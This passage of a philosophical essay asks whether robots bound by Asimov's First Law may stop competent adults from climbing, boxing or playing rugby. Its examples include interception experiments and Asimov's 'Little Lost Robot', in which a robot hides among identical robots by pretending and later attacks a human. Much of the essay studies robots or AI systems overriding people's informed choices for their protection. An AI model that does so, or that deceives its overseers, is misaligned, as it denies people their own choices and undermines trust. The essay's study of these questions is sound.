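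However, even a small causal effect would outweigh the risk of a race. At two micromorts, a race shortens the life expectancy of a runner with forty years left to live by about 42 minutes (0.000002 × 40 years). If jogging caused only a hundredth of the 3.2-year difference, it would still add nearly twelve days to life expectancy, enough to offset the cardiac risk of about 400 races. Less serious injuries would need a separate calculation. *Mortality in long-distance running races in Sweden* cites reviews in which between 1 and 20 per cent of marathon runners needed medical attention, mostly for moderate muscle and joint problems.

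More exercise is not necessarily better, and researchers have not settled how much hard exercise is best for the heart. Zhang and colleagues describe evidence that lifelong male endurance athletes have more plaque in their coronary arteries than healthy men who are not athletes. They also cite a study of more than 5,000 adults in which the more active people had more calcium in their arteries but did not consistently have more heart attacks or other cardiovascular events.

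Premise 3 also compares a ban only with doing nothing, although there is often a better option than either. Between 2000–2009 and 2010–2023, the rate of cardiac arrest in American long-distance races hardly changed (0.54 to 0.60 per 100,000), but the death rate halved. Healio (2025) reports that 42 of 59 people with cardiac arrest died in the earlier period and 59 of 176 in the later one. Jonathan Kim, who led the research, credits rapid resuscitation. All the survivors he interviewed had received CPR, and most had immediate access to a defibrillator. A robot waiting along the course with a defibrillator could save many of the people a ban would save, without stopping anyone from running.

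Bans can also fail to stop the activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* reports the argument that criminalizing boxing would drive it underground, where it might do more harm. A robot that could stop every fight would avoid this problem, but if it only locked the gym, the fights might move somewhere more dangerous.

### One person, three objectives

So far "loss" has meant whatever the designer decides to count. Suppose Anna takes up climbing, and a robot is choosing between three ways for her to spend her weekends over the coming year. Suppose also that:

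- she would climb on 50 days, at 10 micromorts a day;
- she has 50 years left to live;
- a year of regular exercise of either kind would add 20 days to her life, before the risk of a fatal fall.

The climbing carries a total risk of 500 micromorts, which shortens her life expectancy by about 9 days (0.0005 × 50 years). The net gain from climbing is therefore about 11 days. In the last column, Anna rates each option from 0 to 100 after taking the dangers into account.

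| Option | Expected injuries in the year | Change in life expectancy | Anna's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sofa | 0.01 | 0 | 40 |
| Exercise bike | 0.05 | +20 days | 30 |
| Climbing | 0.20 | +11 days | 80 |

If the robot's objective is to minimize injuries, it will keep Anna on the sofa and forbid both rugby and the exercise bike.

If the robot's objective is to give her the longest life, it has to make her ride the bike. Forbidding climbing wouldn't be enough, because the sofa is the worst of the three options for her lifespan. If the bike broke down, the robot would have to choose climbing over the sofa. Forced exercise is the kind of Spartan regime that Feinberg reported as a worry about paternalistic states.

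If the objective is what Anna values, the robot lets her climb. But if the danger from a coming storm lowered her own rating of that day's climb below 40, the robot would have a reason to keep her at home. The robot would also need to know her ratings, and it could easily get them wrong if it guessed them from her age or medical records.

The First Law doesn't specify which objective to use, but its wording fits the first two better than the third. It requires the robot to prevent harm, and a dull weekend is not obviously a harm. A designer who reads the law narrowly will build a robot that protects Anna's bones or her lifespan but keeps her from doing most of what she wants.

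### Danger as part of the value

Under Anna's rating of 80, danger is a cost that the pleasures of climbing outweigh. The philosopher J. S. Russell argues that danger can itself be part of a sport's value, and *Remote Sport* (Howe, 2008) sets out his argument. Russell defines a dangerous sport as one that carries a significant risk of losing or seriously impairing a basic human capacity, and the risk must be more than modestly higher than in the participant's everyday life. (He classes bungee jumping separately, as a dangerous amusement.) When people choose to face such danger, the sport tests their judgment, body, will and emotions at once, as ordinary life seldom does. By meeting the test they discover what they are capable of and extend it, which Russell calls "self-affirmation".

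If Russell is right, a robot that counts danger only as a loss is making a mistake. Suppose the robot stands at the foot of the cliff and can catch Anna every time she falls. It never touches her unless she slips, and her expected loss drops almost to zero. But she knows she can't die, so on his view the climb has lost some of what made it worth doing.

Howe objects that risk must be secondary. If risk were the point, Anna could get it more easily by driving blindfolded. Climbers want to reach the top and go home unharmed, and they take great care over their ropes and equipment. On Howe's account, they climb despite the risk, because risky climbs are often more difficult and so more satisfying to complete. The robot at the foot of the cliff doesn't make the climb any less difficult, so it would take away less from the experience than Russell's argument suggests.

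Howe does allow that risk adds something to climbing, because it forces climbers to concentrate completely and because the value of acting in spite of fear disappears if the fear does. That seems right, since removing danger can make a climb worse even though danger isn't the goal. A designer should count the loss of danger as a possible drawback of protection, and expect it to matter a lot to some climbers and not at all to others. The argument doesn't justify dangers that don't test the climber, such as a frayed rope that nobody has noticed.

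Howe also objects that the climber may not be the only one who suffers. She quotes the writer Robert Macfarlane, who thinks that people who regularly take big risks in the mountains must be profoundly selfish or else incapable of sympathy for those who love them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument, that the medical costs to the public could justify a ban on American college football. An expected-loss rule can include these losses, and for a climber with young children they may be large. But a robot that stopped Anna from climbing because of them would be protecting other people rather than acting for her own good.

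## Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Even if a ban would do Anna less harm than the match, the robot has to stop her only if standing by would itself break the First Law (premise 4). In "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947), Asimov imagined robots whose makers had removed the duty to prevent harm.

### "Little Lost Robot"

The story takes place at Hyper Base, a research station on an asteroid, where the work exposes people to weak gamma radiation. People can tolerate it for a limited time, but it destroys a robot's brain almost at once. The base's robots kept running into the radiation to rescue people who were in no real danger, reasoning that someone who was safe for the moment might forget to leave. To prevent these losses, the manufacturer supplied several robots whose First Law forbids harming a human being but leaves out the inaction clause.

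Gerald Black, a physicist who has fallen behind with his work, angrily tells one of these robots to go and lose itself. It obeys by hiding among 62 robots that look exactly like it and have the full Law. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, considers the missing robot dangerous. Her colleague Peter Bogert doesn't, and demands one example of how it could hurt anyone. Her answer, in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), has four steps:

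1. The robot drops a heavy weight above a man. It knows that it is strong and fast enough to snatch the weight away before it lands, so letting go does not break the Law.
2. Once the weight has left its hand, only gravity is acting on the man, and the robot is no longer "the active medium".
3. The robot changes its mind and doesn't catch the weight.
4. Failing to catch it is inaction, which the shortened Law allows. The man dies, although the robot never broke the Law.

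Calvin tries to find the robot by dropping a weight towards a seated man and having a force beam knock it aside at the last moment. She does this ten times, and all 63 robots leap forward every time. Bogert explains that 62 of them couldn't help it, even after they must have realized that the man was safe, but the missing robot was pretending. Calvin then tells the robots that deadly electric cables lie between them and the man, and drops the weight again. This time none moves. One explains that it would have died before it reached him, and that someone else might later have needed it. Calvin finally exposes the missing robot with a trick involving harmless radiation, and it attacks her before Black and Bogert destroy it.

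If real robots reacted like the 62, they would run onto the rugby pitch at every tackle. But Hyper Base arguably changed the wrong premise. Its robots were a nuisance because they acted on the small chance that someone would forget the time, which is a problem with premise 2. A robot that weighed this chance against the disruption to the work could have stayed out of the radiation and still gone in to rescue someone who had collapsed.

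### A duty to catch what you drop

Calvin's objection works because the shortened Law applies to the drop and the failure to catch separately. Most people would say the robot killed the man. The philosopher Philippa Foot would probably agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she counts starting a harmful sequence of events as doing harm, and the robot started this one.

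Another philosopher, Warren Quinn, holds that a person can kill through an object. He imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it crushes someone tied to the track, but lets it run because it is taking him to drowning people he wants to save. Quinn thinks the passenger kills the person on the track. By the same reasoning, a robot that lets the weight keep falling because it wants the man dead kills him with the weight. But Quinn would not call it killing if the passenger had some other reason for not stopping the train and would not have minded if someone else had stopped it. On the same grounds, a robot that dropped the weight and then turned to another job might not count as having killed the man.

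A designer can close this gap by adding a rule that a robot must prevent harm from any danger it has created. The robot would then have to catch the weight whatever its motives, but it would have no duty to stop a rugby match. Calvin's objection therefore defeats the proposal to simply delete the inaction clause, but not every version of that proposal.

The strength of this extra duty is harder to determine. Suppose a woman has poisoned a teapot and can either warn the man who will drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. It seems she must warn him, although she should normally save five people rather than one. But she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. The philosopher Jason Hanna concludes from such cases that letting yourself do harm is neither as bad as doing harm nor the same as merely allowing it.

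Nobody seems to have a settled explanation of why. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report Hanna's argument that promising ways to distinguish this duty from ordinary rescue seem to make it as strong as the ban on doing harm, while promising ways to distinguish it from that ban seem to make it no stronger than ordinary rescue. Ingmar Persson adds that caring more about your own violations than about everyone else's looks self-indulgent. That objection has less force against a robot's designer, who has a practical reason to give priority to the dangers the robot itself creates, because people need to be able to work next to it.

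However, the extra rule doesn't protect the toddler in the pond, because the robot didn't put him there. The toddler's case is a much more serious objection to removing the inaction clause than the falling weight is.

### Is allowing harm as bad as doing it?

The First Law doesn't treat injuring people as worse than allowing them to come to harm. James Rachels defended a similar view in 1975 with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels judges Jones as bad as Smith and concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

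Quinn replies that two wrongs can be equally bad even if one is generally harder to justify. The police need less justification than other citizens to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by anyone else. Similarly, Smith and Jones may be equally bad because neither has any justification, even though Smith's act would need much more. Shelly Kagan also doubts that a single pair of cases can establish a general rule, because a factor might matter in some circumstances but not in others. Rachels's cases also differ from sport, because Jones wants the boy to die and the boy never chose to take a risk.

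Foot and Quinn explain the difference through rights. People have negative rights against interference and positive rights to help, and the negative rights are usually stronger. Quinn argues that a person's body is hers only if her say over it can override other people's greater needs. This supports Anna's freedom to climb. If a robot drags her away from the cliff, it interferes with her body against her will, whereas a robot that lets her climb at most fails to help her.

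Frances Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn's argument doesn't single out negative rights, since a rule that gave priority to rights over the upper half of the body would also give people some say. Fiona Woollard tries to fill this gap by arguing that our bodies and belongings are truly ours only if other people may not harm them and we need not always use them for other people's benefit. She concludes that we need both a ban on doing harm and some permission to allow it.

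A robot has a weaker claim to that permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm has observed that reasons based on the victim's moral status apply to machines as well as people, but those based on the agent's own point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences. A passer-by can refuse a dangerous rescue because she has her own life to live. A robot without experiences has no such excuse, and Asimov's Laws rank its own survival last. It therefore has less justification than a person for failing to help, though this doesn't make it any more justified in grabbing a climber.

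A robot's decision can change if it gives extra weight to harm it causes itself. In the earlier case, Anna would lose an expected 1.25 days from a match and half a day from a ban. A robot that gives equal weight to harm it causes and harm it fails to prevent will stop the match. If it weighs harm it causes three times as heavily, the ban counts as 1.5 days and the robot lets her play.

This weight can't be infinite, because rescues often hurt people a little. Clarke gives the example of Asimov's first robot story, in which Robbie snatches a girl, Gloria, out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. A robot that could never do harm would have left her there. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a similar, unintended result in a model of a smart home during a fire at night. The home's rules barred it from using any bad effect as a means to a good one.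 People needed the lights to get out, but turning them on used electricity, which counted as slightly bad, so the system ruled out the evacuation.

### Watching, holding the rope and supplying the equipment

Foot distinguishes four ways in which someone can be involved in a harmful sequence of events. Applied to a robot at a cliff, they are:

| What the robot does | Foot's term | Doing or allowing |
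| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushes Anna off a ledge | Initiating | Doing |
| Keeps a winch running while it drags her towards the edge | Sustaining | Doing |
| Removes a net that would have caught her | Enabling | Allowing |
| Watches her fall when it could have caught her | Forbearing to prevent | Allowing |

If the robot watches Anna fall when it could have caught her, it has allowed her to fall. Premise 4 is correct to that extent, but it doesn't follow that allowing the fall was wrong.

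Removing the net is more controversial. Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count it as doing harm, because the robot acts. Jeff McMahan thinks that someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm if she provided the protection herself and it either needed her continued effort or had not yet started working. Otherwise, in his view, she does harm, and so does a robot that removes another climber's net.

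Suppose that the robot is holding Anna's rope and lets go. The robot provided this protection and must keep holding for it to last, so McMahan's test seems to imply that the robot merely allows her to fall. That is hard to accept, because Anna left the ground relying on the robot. Foot's remark about an actor who fails to turn up is more helpful. He spoils the performance and doesn't merely allow it to be spoiled, even though he does nothing. Similarly, a robot that has agreed to hold the rope does harm if it lets go, and a designer who removed the inaction clause should still require it to hold on.

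If the robot hands Anna a sound rope and good shoes, it helps make the climb possible, but it doesn't start her fall or remove anything that would have stopped it. The rope may save her. But if the robot knows the rope is frayed, handing it to her gives her false protection and helps create the danger. A robot with a duty to prevent harm from dangers it helps create would then have to warn her.

### Experiments with interception

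Engineers have built robots with a version of the inaction clause. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small mobile robot with a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot and its surroundings to predict the results of each possible action. The robot chose the action least dangerous for the human, even if that meant a collision. If all actions were equally safe for the human, it chose one that was safe for itself.

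Winfield (2014) describes the experiment on his blog, in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. A second robot played the human and headed straight for a virtual hole that it could not detect. The first robot left its own route and moved into the second robot's path, which triggered the second robot's collision avoidance and turned it away from the hole. This worked in every run.

The researchers then added a second "human", so that the robot had to choose. In 33 runs, it saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had time to save at least one, but it sometimes started towards one, detected the other and kept changing direction until it was too late. The researchers had deliberately given it no rule for choosing, partly because they thought ethicists should write one.

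The consequence engine gives no special weight to harm that the robot does itself. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that it looks for both direct bad consequences, such as hitting someone, and indirect ones, such as failing to intercept someone in danger. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield justify a collision by arguing that falling into the hole would be worse. The design therefore assumes premise 4. This was partly for convenience, since a simulation can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to see how to build a robot whose ethics rest on duties, as Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* notes.

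Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, repeated the idea with two humanoid robots in an arena measuring 3 by 2.5 metres. Two tables marked possible destinations, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. The protective robot inferred the "human's" destination from the direction of its gaze and predicted a straight path there. It then simulated up to five moves of its own: going to either table, or to one of three points along that path. It scored the human's safety as:

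Safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the predicted final distance, in metres, between the human and the dangerous table. Safety is about 0.08 at the table itself and 0.92 half a metre away. If a move would leave the human's safety at 0.75 or less (about 36 centimetres from the table), the robot ignored its orders and its own safety when scoring that move. To avoid needless switching, it enforced the best move only if that move beat the next best by at least 0.2.

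The robot avoided the dangerous table when left to itself, but went there when the "human" ordered it to. When the "human" walked towards danger, the robot blocked the way. It did this even when the "human" had ordered it to go to the other table, and carried out the order afterwards.

Neither design lets the robot ask whether the person means to go there. Vanderelst and Winfield's model assumes that the human walks straight to the goal, is less safe near the dangerous table, stops within half a metre of the robot, and prefers the robot to follow the human's orders. The model doesn't represent whether the human knows about the danger or has accepted it. The robot also recognized only two spoken sentences, each an order to go to one of the tables, so a person could not have told it that she knew the risk and wanted to go on.

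This omission did no harm in the laboratory, because the "human" was a machine with no wishes to override. At a real cliff, the same program would correctly infer Anna's goal from her looking at the rock face and walking towards it, then use that goal to work out where to block her. It would also fail if she walked around the robot, since the method relies on people stopping when the robot blocks them.

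Formal checking would not reveal this problem. Dennis and Fisher describe a similar interception system that ranked two or three possible actions by Asimov's Laws. They checked every combination of rankings and confirmed that the system broke the Third Law only if every alternative broke the First or Second. As they point out, this showed that the program followed its rules, but not that the rules matched the values of the people affected.

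### How much of the duty to keep

A designer who dislikes the full inaction clause could remove the duty to prevent harm, limit it to rescue after an accident, or limit it to harm the person has not chosen to risk.

Roger MacBride Allen explored the first option in a trilogy that began with *Caliban* (1993), set in Asimov's fictional universe and based on an outline Asimov approved. In the novels, the roboticist Fredda Leving designs robots with New Laws. The first forbids a robot to harm a human being and, like the shortened Law at Hyper Base, has no inaction clause. The second requires robots to cooperate with people but not to obey them, and a fourth allows them to do whatever they like within the other three. Leving worries that constant service and protection have made people dependent. Her concern is closer to the worry about sport than the practical problem at Hyper Base was. Her robots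 could let people play rugby, but they would save a drowning toddler only if they wanted to. Her first law, as worded, has the same gap that Calvin found.

If a robot had a duty to rescue people only after an accident, it could let Anna play and bring the stretcher if she got hurt. But Robbie would have had to wait until the tractor hit Gloria, and some accidents kill people before anyone can rescue them. It is also unclear when an accident begins. If Anna's begins when she slips, the robot can tighten her rope before she hits the ground. Even then, the robot would have to let a walker step into a hole she hadn't noticed.

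A duty to prevent only unchosen harm deals better with these cases:

| Situation | Full inaction clause | No duty to prevent | Rescue after an accident | Prevent unchosen harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A toddler walks towards a pond | Stop him | No duty | Pull him out | Stop him |
| A walker hasn't noticed a hole | Stop her | No duty | Help her out | Stop her |
| Anna sets out to climb | Stop her | No duty | Let her go | Let her go |
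| Anna has broken her leg on the cliff | Help her | No duty | Help her | Help her |

As with the broken collarbone, Anna accepted the risk but didn't agree to go without help afterwards. But a robot must be able to tell whether someone has chosen a risk, which depends on what she knows and whether she is able to decide. The experimental robots could not do this. A robot with only a second to act will sometimes stop a climber who has chosen the risk or let a confused walker fall.

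This option leaves premise 4 largely intact. A robot that lets Anna climb still allows any fall it could have prevented, but it is not at fault, because she chose the risk. The option therefore depends on rejecting premise 5, as does a definition of harm that leaves out accepted risks.

It would have worked better at Hyper Base than the shortened Law. The workers had chosen to spend a safe length of time in the radiation, so the robots would have had no reason to run in after them. Workers who forgot the time would have stayed longer than they had chosen, so a robot outside could have watched the clock and called them out when they had to leave.

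## Whether competent adults may be protected against their will

A robot that prevents only unchosen harm would let Anna climb. This assumes that her choice can release the robot from its duty to protect her, but according to Premise 5, it cannot. To test the premise fairly, suppose that nothing impairs Anna's choice. She is sober, knows the risks, has thought about the climb for weeks and is under no pressure. The robot still calculates that she would be better off at home.

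### What paternalism is

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism by three conditions. On his definition, a robot acts paternalistically towards Anna when:

1. its action or omission interferes with her liberty or autonomy;
2. it does so without her consent;
3. it does so only because it believes that this will improve her welfare, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

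The second condition doesn't require Anna to object. If the robot secretly let the air out of her tires so that she missed a match, it would have acted paternalistically even though she had no chance to object. Dworkin wonders whether the third condition is too strict, because people often interfere for several reasons at once.

The third condition separates paternalism from other reasons for doing exactly the same thing. Suppose Anna takes up boxing and the robot locks the door of the gym:

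| Why the robot locks the door | Kind of reason |
| --- | --- |
| Anna might damage her brain | Paternalism |
| A promoter, whom it locks out, would put on a fight in which Anna might damage her brain | Impure paternalism |
| The crowd might riot and hurt people outside | Protecting third parties |
| Boxing would make Anna cruel, which would be bad for her | Moral paternalism |
| Boxing is degrading, whether or not it is bad for anyone | Legal moralism |

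Paternalism is "impure" when it restricts people other than those it protects. The promoter exposes Anna to harm, but she has agreed to it, so the reason for stopping him is still paternalistic.

Dworkin's example of legal moralism is dwarf tossing, a bar contest to see who can throw a dwarf the farthest. The dwarf is paid and wears a helmet. A legal moralist might want to ban the contest even if nobody got hurt, because they consider it wrong. The First Law covers only harm to humans, so it doesn't give a robot this reason to intervene.

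Soft paternalism permits interference only when a person's choice isn't voluntary enough, or to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism sometimes permits it even when the choice is fully voluntary. Premise 5 requires hard paternalism, since under that premise nothing the players want can release the robot.

Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalists, who interfere only with the means people choose to reach their ends, from strong paternalists, who interfere with the ends as well. A weak paternalist may hold back a man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, but only a strong paternalist may hold him back if he jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, similarly asks whether a person is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook or only by an outside one. Anna isn't confused about how to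 get what she wants, so to justify stopping her, the robot's designer would have to claim that she is wrong to want the climb as much as she does.

### The case against

The classic objection is John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Andre and Velasquez quote the passage at length in *For Your Own Good*.

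One of Mill's arguments concerns knowledge. With a step that he needs but that is easy to miss (the fourth), it is roughly:

1. Each person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, and cares most about her own life.
2. Outsiders who interfere have to rely on general assumptions, which are often wrong or don't fit the case.
3. Interference for a person's own good therefore usually makes her worse off.
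4. Outsiders can't reliably pick out the exceptions.
5. They should therefore never interfere for a person's own good.

The argument would allow outsiders to interfere in any exceptions they could identify. In *Paternalism*, a paper that predates his encyclopedia entry of the same title, Dworkin concludes that a utilitarian argument of this kind can establish only a presumption against interference. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in The New York Review of Books that whether Mill was right about people's judgment is largely an empirical question.

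Mill's other argument, from individuality, doesn't require people to choose well. He thought that mental and moral powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". Anna learns to judge rock and weather by deciding for herself when to turn back, and a robot that always decides for her will leave her worse at it. Mill also thought that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode". Even if the robot's plan for Anna's weekends were better in other respects, her life is good partly because she planned it.

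Both points are matters of degree. A single ban leaves Anna thousands of other decisions to practice on, and a fatal fall would end her development. A designer could include the loss from being overruled in the robot's calculation. In the earlier example, Anna would lose 1.25 days from a match and half a day from a ban. If being overruled takes the equivalent of another day from her, the total loss from a ban is 1.5 days and the robot lets her play. If the match were twice as dangerous, the robot would stop her.

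Feinberg rejects this kind of trade. He writes that a life someone endangers by his own rashness "belongs to him and to no one else", and that for this reason alone the decision must be his. He compares a person's authority over her life to a nation's authority over its territory, which doesn't depend on how well it governs. On this view, Anna may climb even if she is making a mistake and overruling her would do her no harm.

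Arneson thinks the comparison proves more than Feinberg wants. The United States may not send troops into Mexico to stop the Mexican government from acting on demonstrably false economic theories. If sovereignty protects a badly informed nation, it should also protect a badly informed person, yet Feinberg lets others step in when a choice isn't voluntary enough. This objection challenges soft paternalism, but it doesn't support premise 5, because Anna would have more freedom under Arneson's reasoning than under Feinberg's.

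Arneson's other objection is more damaging. Rights protect interests, and an infringement can damage an interest a lot or hardly at all. A law that requires seat belts and a theocracy that dictates almost every important choice are both paternalistic, but only the theocracy takes over a person's life. When the interference is slight and an enormous amount of the person's good is at stake, Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right. That seems correct, so Anna's authority over her life is probably not absolute, though it can still be strong enough to protect her climbing.

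According to *Paternalism at a Distance* (Turner, 2024), Jonathan Quong holds that paternalism is wrong because of the attitude behind it. On his view, a paternalist judges another adult unable to advance her own interests effectively, and so denies her status as a free and equal citizen. Anna may well feel treated this way if the robot locks the gate to her but lets her teammates through.

Turner replies that if the judgment is justified, it is hard to see how acting on it can be wrong merely because it is unflattering. He thinks the real danger is to people's social standing, because an individual who singles someone out may stigmatize them, while a general law stigmatizes nobody in particular. A ban can be good for one player and bad for another, so the earlier calculations favored designing a robot to assess each player separately. On Turner's view, however, a uniform rule would be more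 respectful.

LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarizes a paper by the philosopher Jonathan Parry, who argues that competent people have a right to control how others use their good, just as they have a right to control how others use their bodies and property. If a neighbor takes Anna's car without asking and brings it back repaired, she is better off, but he still had no right to take it. Similarly, a robot that drags her home for her own good uses that good without her permission. Van Oosterum groups Parry with David Enoch and Daniel Groll, who also exclude a person's good as a reason for acting against her will. Enoch and Groll say that the protector must not act from that reason, while Parry says that the reason cannot justify the act. Parry's version is easier to apply to a robot because it doesn't depend on whether the robot has motives.

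### The case for

In *Against Autonomy* (2012), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that people make predictable errors of reasoning, and that psychologists have shown Mill to be wrong about how well people choose. According to the part of Sunstein's review reprinted by TheBlaze (2013), she holds that people eat too much, borrow too much and save too little. She concludes that a government should decide whether to coerce them by weighing the benefits of each measure against its drawbacks, even where people harm only themselves.

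One such error is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) describes its results as "internalities", or costs that people impose on their future selves. An employee who wants a comfortable retirement but never gets round to saving for it is failing by her own standards, and a rule that made her save would help her get what she wants. Conly's argument works well in that case, but it is much weaker against Anna, who has considered the climb for weeks and still wants what she wanted when she planned it.

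Errors also vary from person to person, and interventions often affect the wrong people. Sunstein cites evidence that graphic warnings on sugary drinks have less effect on people with self-control problems, whom they are supposed to help, than on other people. He adds that a ban can hurt people who benefit greatly from an activity while helping those who lose only a little by it. A ban on climbing would do the most harm to the most devoted climbers, who are also the least likely to be climbing by mistake.

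Another argument appeals to later regret. Andre and Velasquez point out that a motorcyclist who refuses to wear a helmet is more likely to wear one after an accident, and that making him wear one protects his later self from his present one. Arneson describes young people who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, although they know older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view the present self has authority over the future one, so the young may smoke, and they may take on debts they will still owe when they later think them foolish.

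That answer is harsh on the sixty-year-old with lung disease. But regret is a worse guide in sport than in smoking, because it may depend only on how things turned out. If one player in a hundred breaks a collarbone and regrets the match, the other 99 may be glad they played. The injured player's regret doesn't show that she chose badly, just as losing a fair bet doesn't show that the odds were poor. People also regret what they never tried, and a robot that kept Anna off every cliff would leave her with many regrets of that kind.

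A third argument is that restricting freedom now can preserve more of it later. Dworkin attributes this reasoning to Mill, who would not let people sell themselves into slavery, and notes that it could also justify a ban on drugs that destroy the mind. The argument is strongest for risks of death or severe brain injury, which take away the power to choose. It is weak for most rugby injuries, such as a broken collarbone, which hardly affect that power.

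The argument is also weak for Anna's climbing. On the earlier figures, a year with fifty days of climbing shortens her life expectancy by about nine days compared with a year on the sofa. A ban would therefore give her about nine more days in which to make her own choices, but it would prevent her from choosing to climb on fifty days.

Dworkin also describes a defense that justifies interference if everyone would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motives. People who know that they discount the future might agree to compulsory seat belts, and people who know that anyone can become depressed might agree to a short delay before a suicide. Climbers seem much less likely to agree to a ban on climbing, because it would stop them from doing what they set out to do, whereas a seat belt takes a few seconds to fasten and leaves the journey unchanged.

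Premise 5 therefore seems false for Anna, even if Arneson is right that no right against paternalism is absolute. The interference is severe, the expected gain is small, and she has made no obvious error. The choice between Feinberg and Arneson matters only where a small interference would prevent a very large harm.

### A protector that predicts better

Suppose now that the robot can predict from the way Anna runs which matches will end in a torn ligament, and is nearly always right. Mill's argument from knowledge then looks much weaker. According to Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026), Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek base their case for free choice on what people know. Sunstein hopes that AI systems that recommend options could correct people's errors while leaving the choice to them. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to that paper, draws the uncomfortable conclusion that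 if people should be free because they know best, the case for freedom weakens as AI improves.

However, the robot is better than Anna only at predicting injuries. It improves the estimate of how likely a torn ligament is, but the expected-loss calculation also depends on how much a torn ligament or a missed match matters to her. A machine might learn to predict that too. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) raises the possibility that systems built to predict the preferences of incapacitated patients could one day overrule what competent patients say they want, though it doesn't recommend this.

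Some choices also change the person who makes them. A teenager who becomes a professional boxer may end up with values she can't imagine now, and she would have ended up with different ones as a nurse. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that people facing such "transformative" choices can't know, even in principle, which option has the greater expected value, and that AI can't work it out for them. Even a robot that could predict the boxer's injuries perfectly couldn't determine which life would be better for her.

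The robot can also tell Anna what it knows. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) reads Mill as holding that people are generally best left free unless they know too little about the consequences of their actions. A robot that predicts those consequences better than people do can usually fix this by sharing its predictions. Once Anna understands that her ligament will probably tear, the robot no longer knows more than she does about the risk, and any remaining disagreement is about whether the match is worth it.

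*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training AI models from written principles, includes a similar principle that the model should make clear any risks the user may not have considered and then respect the user's choice. Only one of the paper's several reasons depends on what the machine knows. It says that assuming people can't handle help is "usually mistaken", which could stop being true as machines improve. It also says that users have to live with the consequences and that the choice belongs to them, which remains true even if the machine gets better at predicting injuries.

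Feinberg's and Parry's arguments also survive, because neither depends on Anna being the best judge of her own good. People often think that a husband may interfere with his wife's choices more freely than a stranger may, partly because he knows her so well. In *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Bengtson and Midtgaard deny that this knowledge makes his paternalism any less wrong. If they are right, a robot that has watched Anna for years gains no extra authority over her either.

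Quong's argument is weaker. A prediction about a ligament doesn't imply that Anna is a poor judge of anything, and if the robot has good evidence that she is, Turner's reply applies. It also isn't obvious that a machine claims to be her superior in status, but its designers might if they decided that its users can't run their own lives.

Mill's argument from individuality may get stronger as a machine's advice improves, because people have more reason to defer to a good adviser. The Cosmos Institute describes a cycle in which a person defers to a machine, loses practice, becomes worse at deciding and so has more reason to defer. It cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48 per cent better on practice work and 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. The study concerns schoolwork, so it is only weak evidence about judging a rock face. *The Philosophic Turn for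 AI Agents* (2025) proposes building AI systems that help people to reach their own judgments, instead of arranging their options so that they choose well.

Better prediction also strengthens the case for intervention. A law has to treat all climbers alike, but an accurate robot could stop only the few who were about to make a serious mistake, which would answer much of the objection that bans hurt the wrong people. The hardest case for Feinberg is a robot that can predict, almost for certain, that Anna will die if she climbs today and live if she waits until tomorrow. Stopping her would delay her climb by only a day. In practice she would probably turn back if she believed the robot. If she believed it and went up anyway, Feinberg's principle would require the robot to let her go, while Arneson's would probably allow it to hold her until the next day. Arneson's answer seems better here,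 but very little dangerous sport resembles this case.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and well-being, leaves open when an AI system may resist what a user wants for the sake of the user's long-term flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to promote well-being, would let users choose how much the model pushes back and override it at any time. It concedes that opt-in design doesn't remove all paternalism. Still, if Anna has asked the robot to argue with her about dangerous climbs, she has consented, so its arguing doesn't meet Dworkin's second condition.

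*Ethical Dilemmas and Governance of Paternalism in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that paternalistic AI can constrain doctors as well as patients. A robot would do the same in sport if it kept Anna off the pitch after the team doctor had cleared her to play.

### Boxing

Boxing is a harder case than climbing because it can damage the brain, which people need to make choices. The British Medical Association (BMA) has called for a criminal ban on all boxing. Warburton (1998), in *Freedom to box*, replies that evidence of brain damage justifies a ban only if combined with a further principle, such as that the state may stop adults from risking brain damage. He argues that the BMA's principles, applied consistently, would severely limit individual freedom, and he calls its case a combination of inconsistent paternalism and legal moralism.

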